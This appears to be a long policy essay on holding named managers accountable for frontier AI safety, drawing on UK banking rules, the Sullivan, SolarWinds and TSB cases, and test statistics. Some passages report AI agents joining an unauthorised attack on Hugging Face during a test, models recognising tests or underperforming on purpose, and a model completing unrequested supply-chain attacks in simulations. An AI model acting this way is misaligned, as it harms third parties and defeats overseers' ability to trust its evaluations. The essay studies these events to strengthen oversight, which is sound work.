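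Like the data protection model, the proposal would require every business covered to have one designated specialist. But the 2023 text gives the officer a duty to "ensure the safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory use of AI", whereas a data protection officer only advises and monitors. Holmes's officer would have to guarantee a result with no right to information, no protection from dismissal and no stated power to stop anything. The bill lets ministers fill these gaps through regulations, which could also create offences and fines, so the officer might become personally liable for other people's decisions.

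The bill also has no size threshold. A bakery that used a chatbot to answer customers would need one AI officer, the same number as a frontier AI developer. Ropes & Gray's *Will the AI officer see you now* argues that no single individual should be responsible for AI in an organisation, because legal, technical, product and personnel staff all have a part in it. That is a good objection to making one officer responsible for everything, but a weaker objection to a list like Larkmoor's.

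### Why the decider cannot also be the monitor

The designs compare as follows:

| Role | Independence | Information | Power to stop | Who faces a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer | No instructions, no dismissal for doing the job, no conflicting duties | Early involvement; access to data and operations | None | The company |
| US chief AI officer (2025) | None; also promotes AI | List of the agency's AI uses; record of high-impact ones | Indirect, by revoking waivers or ruling a use high-impact | Nobody under the memo |
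| Holmes's AI officer | None in the bill | No stated right | None stated | Left to ministers |
| UK named manager | None; runs the area | What she asks for, and what reasonable steps require her to ask for | Yes, within her area | The manager and the company |

One person cannot combine the independence of a data protection officer with the accountability of a named manager. The officer is independent because they do not make the decisions, while punishing a manager is worthwhile because the manager does make them.

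Suppose Larkmoor's testers find that a new model helps plan an attack on a water company in 3 of 50 attempts. The chief executive believes monitoring users will catch the remaining cases, and she approves the release. If she were also the reviewer, she would have to judge her own reasoning and decide whether the testers' objection should go to the board. She has money and reputation at stake, but she would be a poor reviewer even if she didn't, because if she misread the test results when she approved the release, she would probably misread them again when she reviewed it. A second person might make mistakes too, but probably not the same ones.

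Giving the monitor a veto does not solve this. Once she can block a release, she in effect approves every release she lets through, and she has an interest in having been right. A veto may still be worthwhile, but somebody else must check how she uses it. Larkmoor's safety lead, who rules on danger thresholds, is already in a similar position and needs someone else to monitor those rulings.

The main objection to having two people is that each may use the other as an excuse. The chief executive can point out that the monitor raised no concerns, and the monitor can reply that she only advises. The UK's rules for banks partly address this by also making the head of internal audit a named manager, who is responsible for the quality of the audits but not for the loans. An AI monitor could likewise face sanctions for concealing a warning or failing to look for problems, but not because a release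 went badly. This would be harsher than the GDPR and would bring back some of the pressure to object to everything, so the law should probably punish only dishonesty and plain neglect.

### When a developer needs both

Independent officers and named managers make each other more effective. A company can overrule its data protection officer and let shareholders pay any fine, but a named manager who must receive the officer's warnings takes a personal risk by overruling them. The officer also needs someone whose decisions she can check. If a law could require only one of the two roles, the named manager would be the better choice, because a warning achieves little when no specific person has to act on it.

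Companies above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's and New York's laws can easily afford both. They most need a monitor for training runs and internal use of unreleased models, because outsiders can examine a released model but usually cannot see these activities. The monitor should report to an independent director, be able to see test results and system logs without asking the executives she monitors, and be free to contact the authority.

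A developer with 60 employees might struggle to find a monitor on its staff who had played no part in building its model. The GDPR lets organisations hire a data protection officer on a service contract, and a small developer could hire its monitor the same way, provided the contractor was not also advising it on how to build the model. A business that only uses somebody else's model for routine work needs neither role, and a rule that covered it would mostly lead to appointments in name only.

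## Giving the named person power to match the responsibility

Larkmoor's map makes its safety lead responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Suppose she asks for two weeks of computing time to test a new model's hacking skills, and the head of research, who controls the computers, gives her three days. She rules on limited results and gets it wrong. The authority will find her listed as responsible for the ruling, even though the head of research caused the mistake.

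Naming a manager who lacks the power to prevent a harm may be worse than naming nobody. The regime punishes her for something she could not have stopped, and it gives whoever could have stopped it a reason to keep her in the job.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents involving automated systems, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447. In these accidents, the human operators took the blame despite having limited control, which protected the reputation of the technology. Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, although a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

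Her subjects were pilots and plant operators. Executives can negotiate their terms and refuse a job, so they deserve less sympathy. But a list of named managers makes it easier to find someone to blame, and a company that helps write the list can choose someone it is willing to lose.

### Security chiefs and money-laundering officers

Many people in the security industry saw the conviction of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer from 2015 to 2017, as a warning to anyone with a similar job. His case fits Elish's pattern less well than they might expect.

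Judge Margaret McKeown (2025) recounts in *USA v. Sullivan* that hackers downloaded the names and licence numbers of some 600,000 people in October 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over a similar breach. Sullivan and his colleagues paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement that described the theft as authorised research. He told Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, that the hackers had signed, but he did not tell Uber's general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that the breach had shown to be wrong. Kalanick's successor fired Sullivan after discovering that he had lied about the breach.

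A jury found Sullivan guilty in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The appeals court upheld the conviction, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review it in June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

Sullivan had authority at Uber. He was its deputy general counsel and supervised some of its official statements to the FTC. On appeal he argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The judges did not decide this, because Uber had such a duty and they were sure the jury had found that he wilfully caused Uber to breach it. A safety lead who helped her company hide an incident from a federal investigation could face the same charge.

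The treatment of Kalanick is closer to Elish's pattern. The Record reports that at Sullivan's sentencing, Judge William Orrick said Kalanick was "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" and asked why he had not been charged. The prosecutor declined to answer.

The SolarWinds case came nearer to blaming a security chief for the state of his company's security. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in the company's software updates. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued SolarWinds and only one of its executives, chief information security officer Timothy Brown, for misleading investors. A judge threw out most of the claims in July 2024 but let a narrow set of fraud claims about security disclosures go ahead against Brown, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement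 Action* (2025).

In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case and gave up the right to bring it again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes this as an exercise of discretion, so the case leaves open how much power a security chief must have before a regulator can fairly blame him. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders had feared the SEC's approach would discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses. An AI safety lead would have the same worry if her written warnings could be used as evidence against her as well as against the executive who ignored them.

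From 2011 to 2014, Steven Smith was the money laundering reporting officer at the UK arm of Sonali Bank, responsible for day-to-day oversight of its defences against money laundering. He was also its compliance officer and data protection officer, and he took the minutes at board meetings that could last a full day. In 2013, auditors found that his department had reviewed 17 trade finance files when the bank's procedures required 75, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2016). The FCA fined him £17,900 and banned him from similar posts, while accepting that he seriously lacked management support and only partly controlled his resources.

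The FCA answered that an officer without support can still speak up. Smith could have kept a record of his warnings, gone to the board or the auditors, asked for independent advice, or reported confidentially to the FCA. He did none of this, and instead assured the board that the controls were working. In his reports for 2011 and 2012, he confirmed that he had enough resources.

The decision seems fair on those facts because it holds an officer with little power responsible for raising the alarm, which he could do, and not just for the failure of controls he lacked the means to run. The outcome for his boss, the chief executive Mohammad Ataur Rahman Prodhan, is harder to defend. Prodhan was responsible for giving Smith enough authority, independence and resources. The FCA decided in 2018 to fine him £76,400, but he challenged the decision. By 2022 he had retired in Bangladesh and had no assets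 in the UK, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) replaced the fine with a public censure. Only Smith, who settled early, paid a fine.

### What safety leads can stop

The best-known complaint from an AI safety lead was about resources. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

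OpenAI's safety staff can advise but not veto, since the company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power, and OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied. But directors meet only periodically and can act only on the information they receive.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reports that Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR, said OpenAI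 fired him over how he communicated with METR and put nothing in writing. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI denied that it had fired the three safety researchers for raising concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter describes. OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

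Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not published its findings, but an authority entitled to see the reasons could judge. California's law already protects staff who manage severe risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Outside researchers such as METR are not on that list, so the law would offer limited help to someone fired for talking to them.

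David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned and published his reasons in *The Atlantic*. Financial Express' *'Not nearly careful enough'* reports that he argued the company was moving too fast to take enough care, and that changing its culture would help more than specific rules or new laws. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

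Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic a month earlier with a similar warning about the whole industry. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff who stayed at the company publicly endorsed his view. Anthropic later warned of a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade, according to Financial Express.

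Robinson is probably right that rules cannot make a company careful, but a regulator can check one part of its culture fairly directly by finding out whether objections from the safety staff ever delay anything.

### A test of authority

Before accepting someone as a named manager, a supervisor could check six things:

| Power | What to check | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Veto or delay | The last decision the officer held up, and for how long | Work carried on while she objected |
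| Budget and computing power | What she asked for and what she received | The executive whose work she tests sets the amount |
| Raw test results | Whether she can open the logs herself | She sees only summaries |
| Direct line to the board | Her meetings with directors without the chief executive | Someone else edits her reports |
| Protection from dismissal | Who can remove her, and who must hear the reasons | An executive she has just opposed can fire her |
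| Record of overruled objections | Each objection, the reply and who signed it | No entries in a year of major releases |

Company documents are a poor guide to some of the officer's powers. A supervisor could ask the officer to halt a harmless test run without warning, then time how long the engineers take to obey. An empty record of objections could mean that everyone agreed or that testers kept their doubts to themselves, so the supervisor should also ask them privately whether they had doubts about any recent release.

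An officer who can neither delay a decision nor get her objection recorded should not be the named manager for it. The supervisor should instead require the company to name whoever can overrule her.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out its safety policy, passes the first check on paper, because the officer must approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. A supervisor would still want to know whose decision stands if the officer refuses and the chief executive wants to go ahead.

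The officer also oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, which is weaker than controlling a budget. On access to the board, the officer had to notify directors promptly, under the 2025 version of the policy, of breaches that posed a material risk of catastrophic harm, and the current version requires the board to approve some of the risk reports. The officer's published duties don't settle the other three points. A supervisor would have to check the officer's contract, who can read the test logs, and internal records of disagreement, because a risk report approved by both the officer and the chief executive is unlikely to mention a disagreement.

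In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to ignore or dismiss than an ordinary employee. A successor hired from outside would not have that influence, so the supervisor should repeat the test whenever someone new takes the post. A chief science officer may also have to approve work that he helped to direct, a conflict of interest that European law forbids for data protection officers.

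### Which remedies help

The simplest remedy is to name the chief executive, who can overrule everyone else on the staff. Prodhan's case shows why, since he decided how much support Smith got. The chief executive should not be the only person named, since she cannot check every test. At Larkmoor she already answers for release, so it would help to make her responsible for giving the safety lead enough staff, computing power and access too. She would then have something to lose by allowing three days of testing when the safety lead had asked for two weeks.

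The law could also require anyone who overrules the safety lead to give written reasons. This takes little effort and doesn't change who makes the decision. The head of research would have had to write down why three days were enough and send a copy to the board. Companies may respond with stock phrases drafted by lawyers, and after SolarWinds some will prefer to keep disagreements off paper. The law could make them less inclined to do so by treating a recorded warning as evidence in the safety lead's favour.

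A third option is to let the safety lead report to the authority. Smith had that option and did not use it, which suggests that a right to report is not enough. A duty might work better, because a safety lead who has to report can tell her chief executive that she had no choice. If the duty covered every disagreement, the authority would receive more reports than it could read, and executives might stop confiding in her, so it should apply only when somebody overrules her on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold or whether its safeguards are ready.

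These remedies work best together, because the reasons give the authority something to examine and the report ensures that the authority sees them while it can still act. As the earlier comparison with data protection officers suggested, the company should have to give the authority its reasons before removing the safety lead.

### The objection to a veto

A safety lead with a veto may know little about the harm a delay causes. Suppose a new Larkmoor model is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software. Every month without it leaves some hospitals open to attack. Nobody will trace those attacks to the safety lead, but an attack that uses the model may well be traced to her. She therefore has a personal reason to block the release, and a veto would give the final decision to the person with the most lopsided incentives.

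This is a good argument against a permanent veto over release, but a weak one against a temporary hold. Larkmoor could let its safety lead stop a release for 14 days, after which the chief executive could go ahead by signing written reasons. The safety lead would have time to finish her tests, and the chief executive would still weigh the benefit to hospitals against the danger. The hold also corrects the opposite problem, that the chief executive usually knows more about the benefits and the competition than about the test results.

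The safety lead needs firmer control over factual questions. If a model helped to plan an attack in 3 of 50 attempts, an executive who wants to release it should not be able to change that finding, however useful the model is to hospitals. The executive can argue, under her own name, that the benefits justify the risk.

The right length of a hold depends on what the company can undo. Larkmoor could withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it could not undo harm already done. It could not recall a model's weights after publishing them, so a 14-day hold on publication would be too short, and the board should have to agree before the chief executive lifted it. A pause in a large training run is reversible but can leave expensive computers idle, so a hold of two or three days might be enough if the tests were ready in advance.

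## Judging whether a manager took reasonable steps

A manager with enough power can still use it badly, so when something goes wrong in her area, the authority has to decide whether she did what a competent person in her position would have done. UK financial regulators have a test for this. It works fairly well where people broadly agree on what competent work looks like, but people often disagree about this in frontier AI.

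### What the regulator must prove

To sanction a bank's senior manager under the duty of responsibility, the PRA must show that:

- she was a senior manager at the time;
- the bank broke a regulatory requirement;
- she was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred; and
- she did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of a person in her position to prevent the breach or end it.

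The breach need not be serious, but the PRA must also think it appropriate to act against the manager. If a committee made the decision, she answers for her own part in it.

Documents will usually settle the first three points, so most of the argument will be about the fourth. The PRA compares what the manager did with what it thinks someone in her post could have done at the time, and it does not intend to judge with hindsight. It has published factors that it may weigh, but no list of steps that would guarantee her safety. Applied to the payroll break-in, the factors look like this:

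| What the PRA may weigh | Larkmoor's chief technology officer |
|---|---|
| Size and complexity of the firm | Larkmoor tests dangerous abilities, so it should check its test environments carefully |
| What she knew or ought to have known, given her time in the job and the handover she received | She saw the words "network issues"; the engineer's report was a week old |
| The expertise she had or should have had | She did not have to find the leak herself, but she had to know why a route to the internet mattered |
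| What else she could have done, and how quickly | She could have asked one question or postponed the test |
| Her actual responsibilities and how they met other managers' | Containment was hers, and the safety lead only chose the tests |
| Whether she arranged and monitored any delegation properly | Had she told staff which faults they must report to her in full? |
| The wider circumstances, including how she set priorities and responded to new developments | Had she heard about models escaping from tests at other companies? |

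On these facts she would probably lose, because it would have taken a minute to ask what "network issues" meant.

The PRA also gives examples of steps that may count in a manager's favour. They include reviewing her area when she takes the job, questioning the information she receives, following up problems, getting expert advice and giving control staff enough resources. To check her account, the PRA may look at minutes, emails and recordings of phone calls.

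### Carlos Abarca and the supplier's letter

The PRA's case against Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, shows how a regulator judges reasonable steps in practice. The PRA used a conduct rule instead of the duty of responsibility, but that rule also requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements.

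TSB had about 5.2 million customers and still ran its services on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds. After a takeover bid from the Spanish bank Sabadell, TSB decided in 2015 to move to a new version of Sabadell's system, which Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, would build and run. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain before he joined TSB, which may have made him more willing to trust SABIS.

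SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors with which TSB had no direct contracts. In October 2017 the chief risk officer warned TSB's board in a monthly report that the bank still could not see all the risks in SABIS's service. That month Abarca and other executives reported problems with the few services that had already moved. In some cases testing had missed a defect, and recovery had been too slow.

Abarca did some things well. He played a key part in postponing the migration, which TSB had planned for November 2017. The bank also had many checks. Outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports, and the memo recommending the migration ran to 972 pages.

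On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the new date, SABIS sent Abarca a letter confirming that it was ready. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal nothing worrying. It had asked its four most critical subcontractors for written assurances only the day before. Three had replied, and the fourth replied on 10 April. Almost all of the replies had caveats about outstanding work. On 17 April Abarca told the board in one paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied its confirmation was reliable. The board's papers did not include the letter.

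TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. Online, telephone and mobile banking failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers. TSB had no practical way to return to the Lloyds system, and it took until December to resolve the problems.

The PRA's findings suggest three questions that Abarca should have put to SABIS:

- Have you finished the remaining tests, and what did they show? He never asked for an updated letter.
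- Did you check what your subcontractors promised, or only collect their promises?
- After the failures last autumn, can you run everything else? TSB never formally reassessed SABIS's ability to do so.

The PRA concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job, but it did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. According to the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA had already fined TSB a total of £48.65 million.

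A defensible choice that turns out badly can still fall within the "range of reasonable responses." Abarca's mistake was to treat a supplier's forecast as fact. The paperwork did not help him because he had not questioned its most important part. An AI executive who releases a model because an outside tester expects the last few tests to go well would be in much the same position.

The case has limits as a precedent. Abarca settled, so no tribunal examined whether the PRA had applied the right standard. The PRA could also measure him against written rules on supervising suppliers, which applied even though SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB. No comparable rules cover how a manager should decide whether an AI model is too dangerous to release.

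### AI inside banks and insurers

Financial firms already face a milder version of this problem. More than 75% of UK financial firms were using AI by January 2026, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. That month, MPs on the Treasury Committee accused regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach in their report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). They wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, and on how well those managers must understand the systems they oversee, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026).

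The Treasury and the regulators replied in April. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the "wait and see" description on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Treasury agreed with the MPs that safe adoption of AI offers significant opportunities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

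The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an outgoing regulator, to study how AI would change retail finance. Mills (2026) drew on 140 written submissions and concluded in *The Mills Review* that the senior managers regime still works. No firm asked him to change it, but many were unsure how to comply as they automated more decisions.

Mills sorts uses of AI by what is left for people to do. He thinks it remains clear how a manager can show she was in control when a person uses AI as a tool, works alongside it, or decides after hearing its recommendation. Showing control is harder when AI prepares an action and a person only authorises it, and hardest when AI acts continuously within set limits and people watch the results. In that last case the manager is still accountable, but she may struggle to prove that anyone had meaningful control. Models can also change after the firm approves them, and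 many come from outside suppliers.

He recommends that the FCA clarify how managers can demonstrate reasonable steps in these conditions. Firms should keep testing systems once they are in use and have controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected bounds. He acknowledges that better testing tools, or models that are easier to interpret, could reduce the problem.

The FCA does not have to follow his advice. In July A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected a publication on good and poor practice later in the year. By November the FCA had published findings on good practice, but if David Rundle's complaint about them is right, the MPs' question about how much a manager must understand still has no clear answer.

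A sensible standard would require the manager to be able to explain what the model's tests showed, what they could not show, and what new evidence would change her mind. It would not require her to know how the model works inside, which nobody fully does. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that identifying the responsible manager is one of the first difficulties, because many people may be involved.

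Mills was writing about banks and insurers, but his scale applies to AI developers too. If Larkmoor lets one of its models write and run the tests for the next one, the company's safety lead has moved from deciding to approving. She would need to have people repeat a sample of the tests to show that she had checked anything.

### Three yardsticks for frontier AI

Without detailed rules, an authority could compare a named manager with her counterparts at other developers. This seems fair in that a precaution rivals already take is plainly possible, but it could set too low a standard, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, they compete hard, and they could all be careless at once. Four of them disclosed break-ins or similar failures in 2026, so matching their containment would be weak evidence that a manager had taken reasonable steps.

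In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but the court thought that a whole industry could lag behind what prudence required.

The company's own published framework is a more specific standard. The manager knows in advance what her company promised, and the promises fit its particular models. But because the company writes the framework, it can amend an inconvenient rule shortly before a decision. Its lawyers will also suggest vaguer promises, since the developer that promises most becomes the easiest to punish. TSB had something similar, 15 guiding principles for reducing risk in its migration. In January 2018 its risk staff warned that an April date would mean departing from three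 of them. The PRA recorded this warning but based its case against Abarca on the PRA's outsourcing rules.

An outside standard solves that problem because a company cannot water it down alone. The EU's Code of Practice is one candidate. Mills notes that where there is no full national framework, firms often turn to voluntary standards from bodies such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology. These standards take a long time to write, and he counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. The companies that know most about the risks will also have a large say in the drafting. A manager may also tick off the standard's requirements and stop thinking, which is roughly what happened with SABIS's letter.

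The published framework and the outside standard would work best as minimums. A manager who fell below either would need a good explanation, while meeting both should count strongly in her favour without settling the matter. Industry custom is most useful as evidence against her, since she would need a reason for skipping a precaution that every other developer takes.

Companies will object that their managers can never know in advance whether they have done enough. Senior bankers face the same uncertainty, but they have much more accepted practice to guide them. In the early years, an authority should therefore probably fine only managers who did not ask about risks, ignored the answer or hid it. Where informed experts disagreed about the right decision, a warning would be enough.

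### Hindsight and known incidents

The one warning that mattered looks obvious after a disaster, but beforehand it may have been among hundreds of reports about faults that came to nothing. The PRA's intention not to use hindsight is welcome, but investigators cannot easily set aside what they know about the outcome.

An authority could reduce hindsight bias by giving a few independent experts the manager's records, mixed with records of decisions that went well, without telling them the outcomes. If the experts could not pick out the decision that led to disaster, it was probably within the range of reasonable responses. The exercise would also expose managers who were careless but lucky, though UK regulators cannot use the duty of responsibility against them unless their firm has broken a rule.

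Known incidents raise the standard expected of all managers. Until July 2026, a chief technology officer might have argued that hundreds of AI agents would not join an unauthorised attack on another company during a test. That argument stopped being credible after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The PRA's examples of reasonable steps include awareness of outside developments and key risks, so a manager who had not heard of the attack would be in no better position than one who had.

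A developer's own near misses work the same way, except that its rivals do not know about them. This raises the blindfold problem again, because a company that investigates its near misses thoroughly gives an authority more evidence of what its managers knew. The PRA's test partly addresses this because it includes what the manager ought to have known. An authority could also treat a thorough investigation as a reasonable step.

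### What a clean set of tests can prove

Suppose testers ask a model 300 times for help with a cyberattack and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of refusing all 300 requests, so the tests don't rule out that rate. Over a million similar requests, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 failures.

Lower rates are much harder to detect. A model that fails once in a thousand attempts would pass the 300-run test about 74% of the time, yet would fail about 1,000 times in a million attempts. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives roughly the highest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

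This arithmetic also assumes that the runs are independent. If the testers wrote only ten requests and ran each one 30 times, and the model responds to each repetition in nearly the same way, they have closer to ten results than 300. Ten results with no failures are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26%.

The manager can limit how much depends on the untested part. If she first allows 10,000 uses, a 1% failure rate would mean about 100 failures, which her staff may be able to find and study before she allows a million. This does not help when the harm is so large that one failure would be unacceptable. She then needs a different kind of evidence, such as good reason to think the model lacks the ability to cause it.

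Tests are also a poor guide if the model behaves differently when tested. A model may recognise an artificial task and refuse it, then help with a similar request from a real user. It might also do badly on purpose in a test of its abilities. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack suggests that the agents were paying attention to the fact that they were being tested.

Nobody has a complete solution, but a competent manager could take some steps. Her testers can build tasks from real usage, search the model's written reasoning for signs that it may be treating the task as a test, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour under monitoring afterwards. To check for deliberate underperformance, they can train a copy to do well on the task and see whether its score rises sharply. If they find signs of test recognition, she should give the clean results less weight and say so in writing.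 A manager who knew about the problem and still presented 300 refusals as proof of safety would be repeating Abarca's mistake.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI faced this kind of uncertainty with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards while such a model is still in development.

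OpenAI has no named manager who answers to a public authority for this decision. If there had been one, industry custom would have been little help in judging her, since there were few if any precedents for a model at this level. OpenAI's own framework would have been more useful. It sets out what to do once a model is Critical, but the hard question was what to do when the tests could not settle whether it was.

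Under the UK test, the authority must prove that the manager was careless, but this does not entitle her to presume her model harmless until someone proves it dangerous. If she let work continue under weak controls when her own tests could not exclude a Critical capability, the authority could use that fact to prove carelessness.

By this standard, OpenAI's announcement is good evidence of care, because the company restricted the work before it was sure. The announcement does not show that the company acted soon enough. An authority would want to know when the test results first raised the possibility, who saw them, and what staff and AI agents did with the model between that day and 7 August.

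On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. A release soon after a higher risk classification can be reasonable if the safeguards improved in the meantime. The manager would have to have records showing what improved and who had tried to defeat the new safeguards.

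On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a software supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

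It would be unfair to hold those figures against a manager who first saw them on 28 September. If the Institute had shared them before the release, she would have to explain how she took them into account. Even then, the figures are for the model without its filters, so they are better evidence of how much depends on the filters than of how often the released product would do this.

The opposite objection is that a cautious reading of "cannot rule out" would stop all work, because no developer can rule out everything. Whether work should stop depends on whether there is a specific reason for doubt. Astra's developers had such a reason, because their model came close enough to a defined threshold to warrant a public warning. A manager whose model was far below the threshold could write down why she thought so and carry on.

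### A decision file

A named manager can make it easier to judge whether she took reasonable steps by recording each major decision before she acts on it. She should give a dated copy to someone outside her control, such as the independent director, so that nobody can later change the record to make it look better.

Suppose Larkmoor's chief executive is deciding whether to release the model that helped to plan an attack on a water company in 3 of 50 attempts. Her file might contain the following:

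| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release to paying customers on Larkmoor's own servers; no publication of the weights. Signed by the chief executive on 3 March |
| Evidence of danger | Useful help in 3 of 50 attempts without safeguards. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17% |
| Evidence for the safeguards | No useful help in 300 attempts with filters and monitoring on. Testers used 60 scenarios five times each, so a failure rate near 5% remains possible |
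| Known gaps | In 9 of the 300 attempts, the model's reasoning mentioned that this might be a test |
| Outside incidents considered | The Hugging Face attack; Larkmoor's payroll break-in |
| Dissent | The safety lead wants two more weeks and 1,000 new scenarios. One tester expects attackers to split a plan across several accounts, so that no single conversation looks suspicious |
| Reply to dissent | Two weeks' delay would leave hospitals without a tool that finds flaws in their software. Larkmoor will link accounts that share payment details or devices |
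| Conditions | At most 10,000 customers in the first month. Only customers whose identity Larkmoor has checked may ask about industrial control systems. Staff review alerts within four hours |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Any confirmed case of useful help with an attack on infrastructure. The safety lead can suspend access without asking |
| Review date | 31 March, or sooner if Larkmoor changes the model or learns of a relevant incident elsewhere |

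Suppose an attacker does split a plan across several accounts in the third week, and the water company loses control of a pumping station. The chief executive cannot claim that this was unforeseeable, because her own file contains a tester's prediction of it. The authority would look at her reply. If Larkmoor linked accounts as she had promised, and the attacker got round this with stolen cards and new computers, she may well have acted reasonably. If the engineers never built the link and she did not check before the release, the file would be the best evidence against her.

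## Requiring senior officers to sign for compliance

An attestation is a signed statement by an officer that the company complies with stated requirements. It goes to the authority on a fixed date even if nothing has gone wrong, whereas Larkmoor's decision file stays inside the company unless the authority asks for it.

Suppose Larkmoor's framework promises to test every model for hacking skills before staff use it internally. In May the chief technology officer emails the chief executive that engineers have been using a new model for three weeks without those tests. In June the chief executive signs a statement that Larkmoor has complied with its framework. Nobody has been hurt, but she has knowingly made a false statement to a public authority. The authority can prove this with just the email and the signed statement, whereas under the duty of responsibility it would have had to argue about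 what a competent chief executive should have done.

The officer's exposure is narrow. Her statement would have been true if she had disclosed the three weeks, although the company might have faced a fine. She also would not have lied if nobody had told her about them. An attestation requirement therefore punishes lying about safety and does little about carelessness, though having to sign gives an officer a reason to ask questions first.

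### Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose leaders claimed not to have known about them. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief finance officer of a listed company must sign a certification with every quarterly and annual report, stating that they have read the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and the accounts fairly present the company's condition "in all material respects". They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, and certify that they have evaluated them and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by people who run the controls.

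The second half of the certification matters more for AI because it requires the officer to vouch for the system that was supposed to inform her. An officer who knew nothing could truthfully sign the first half.

The Securities and Exchange Commission enforces section 302 through civil cases. Section 906 adds a separate certification with criminal penalties. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the requirements risks up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is wilful.

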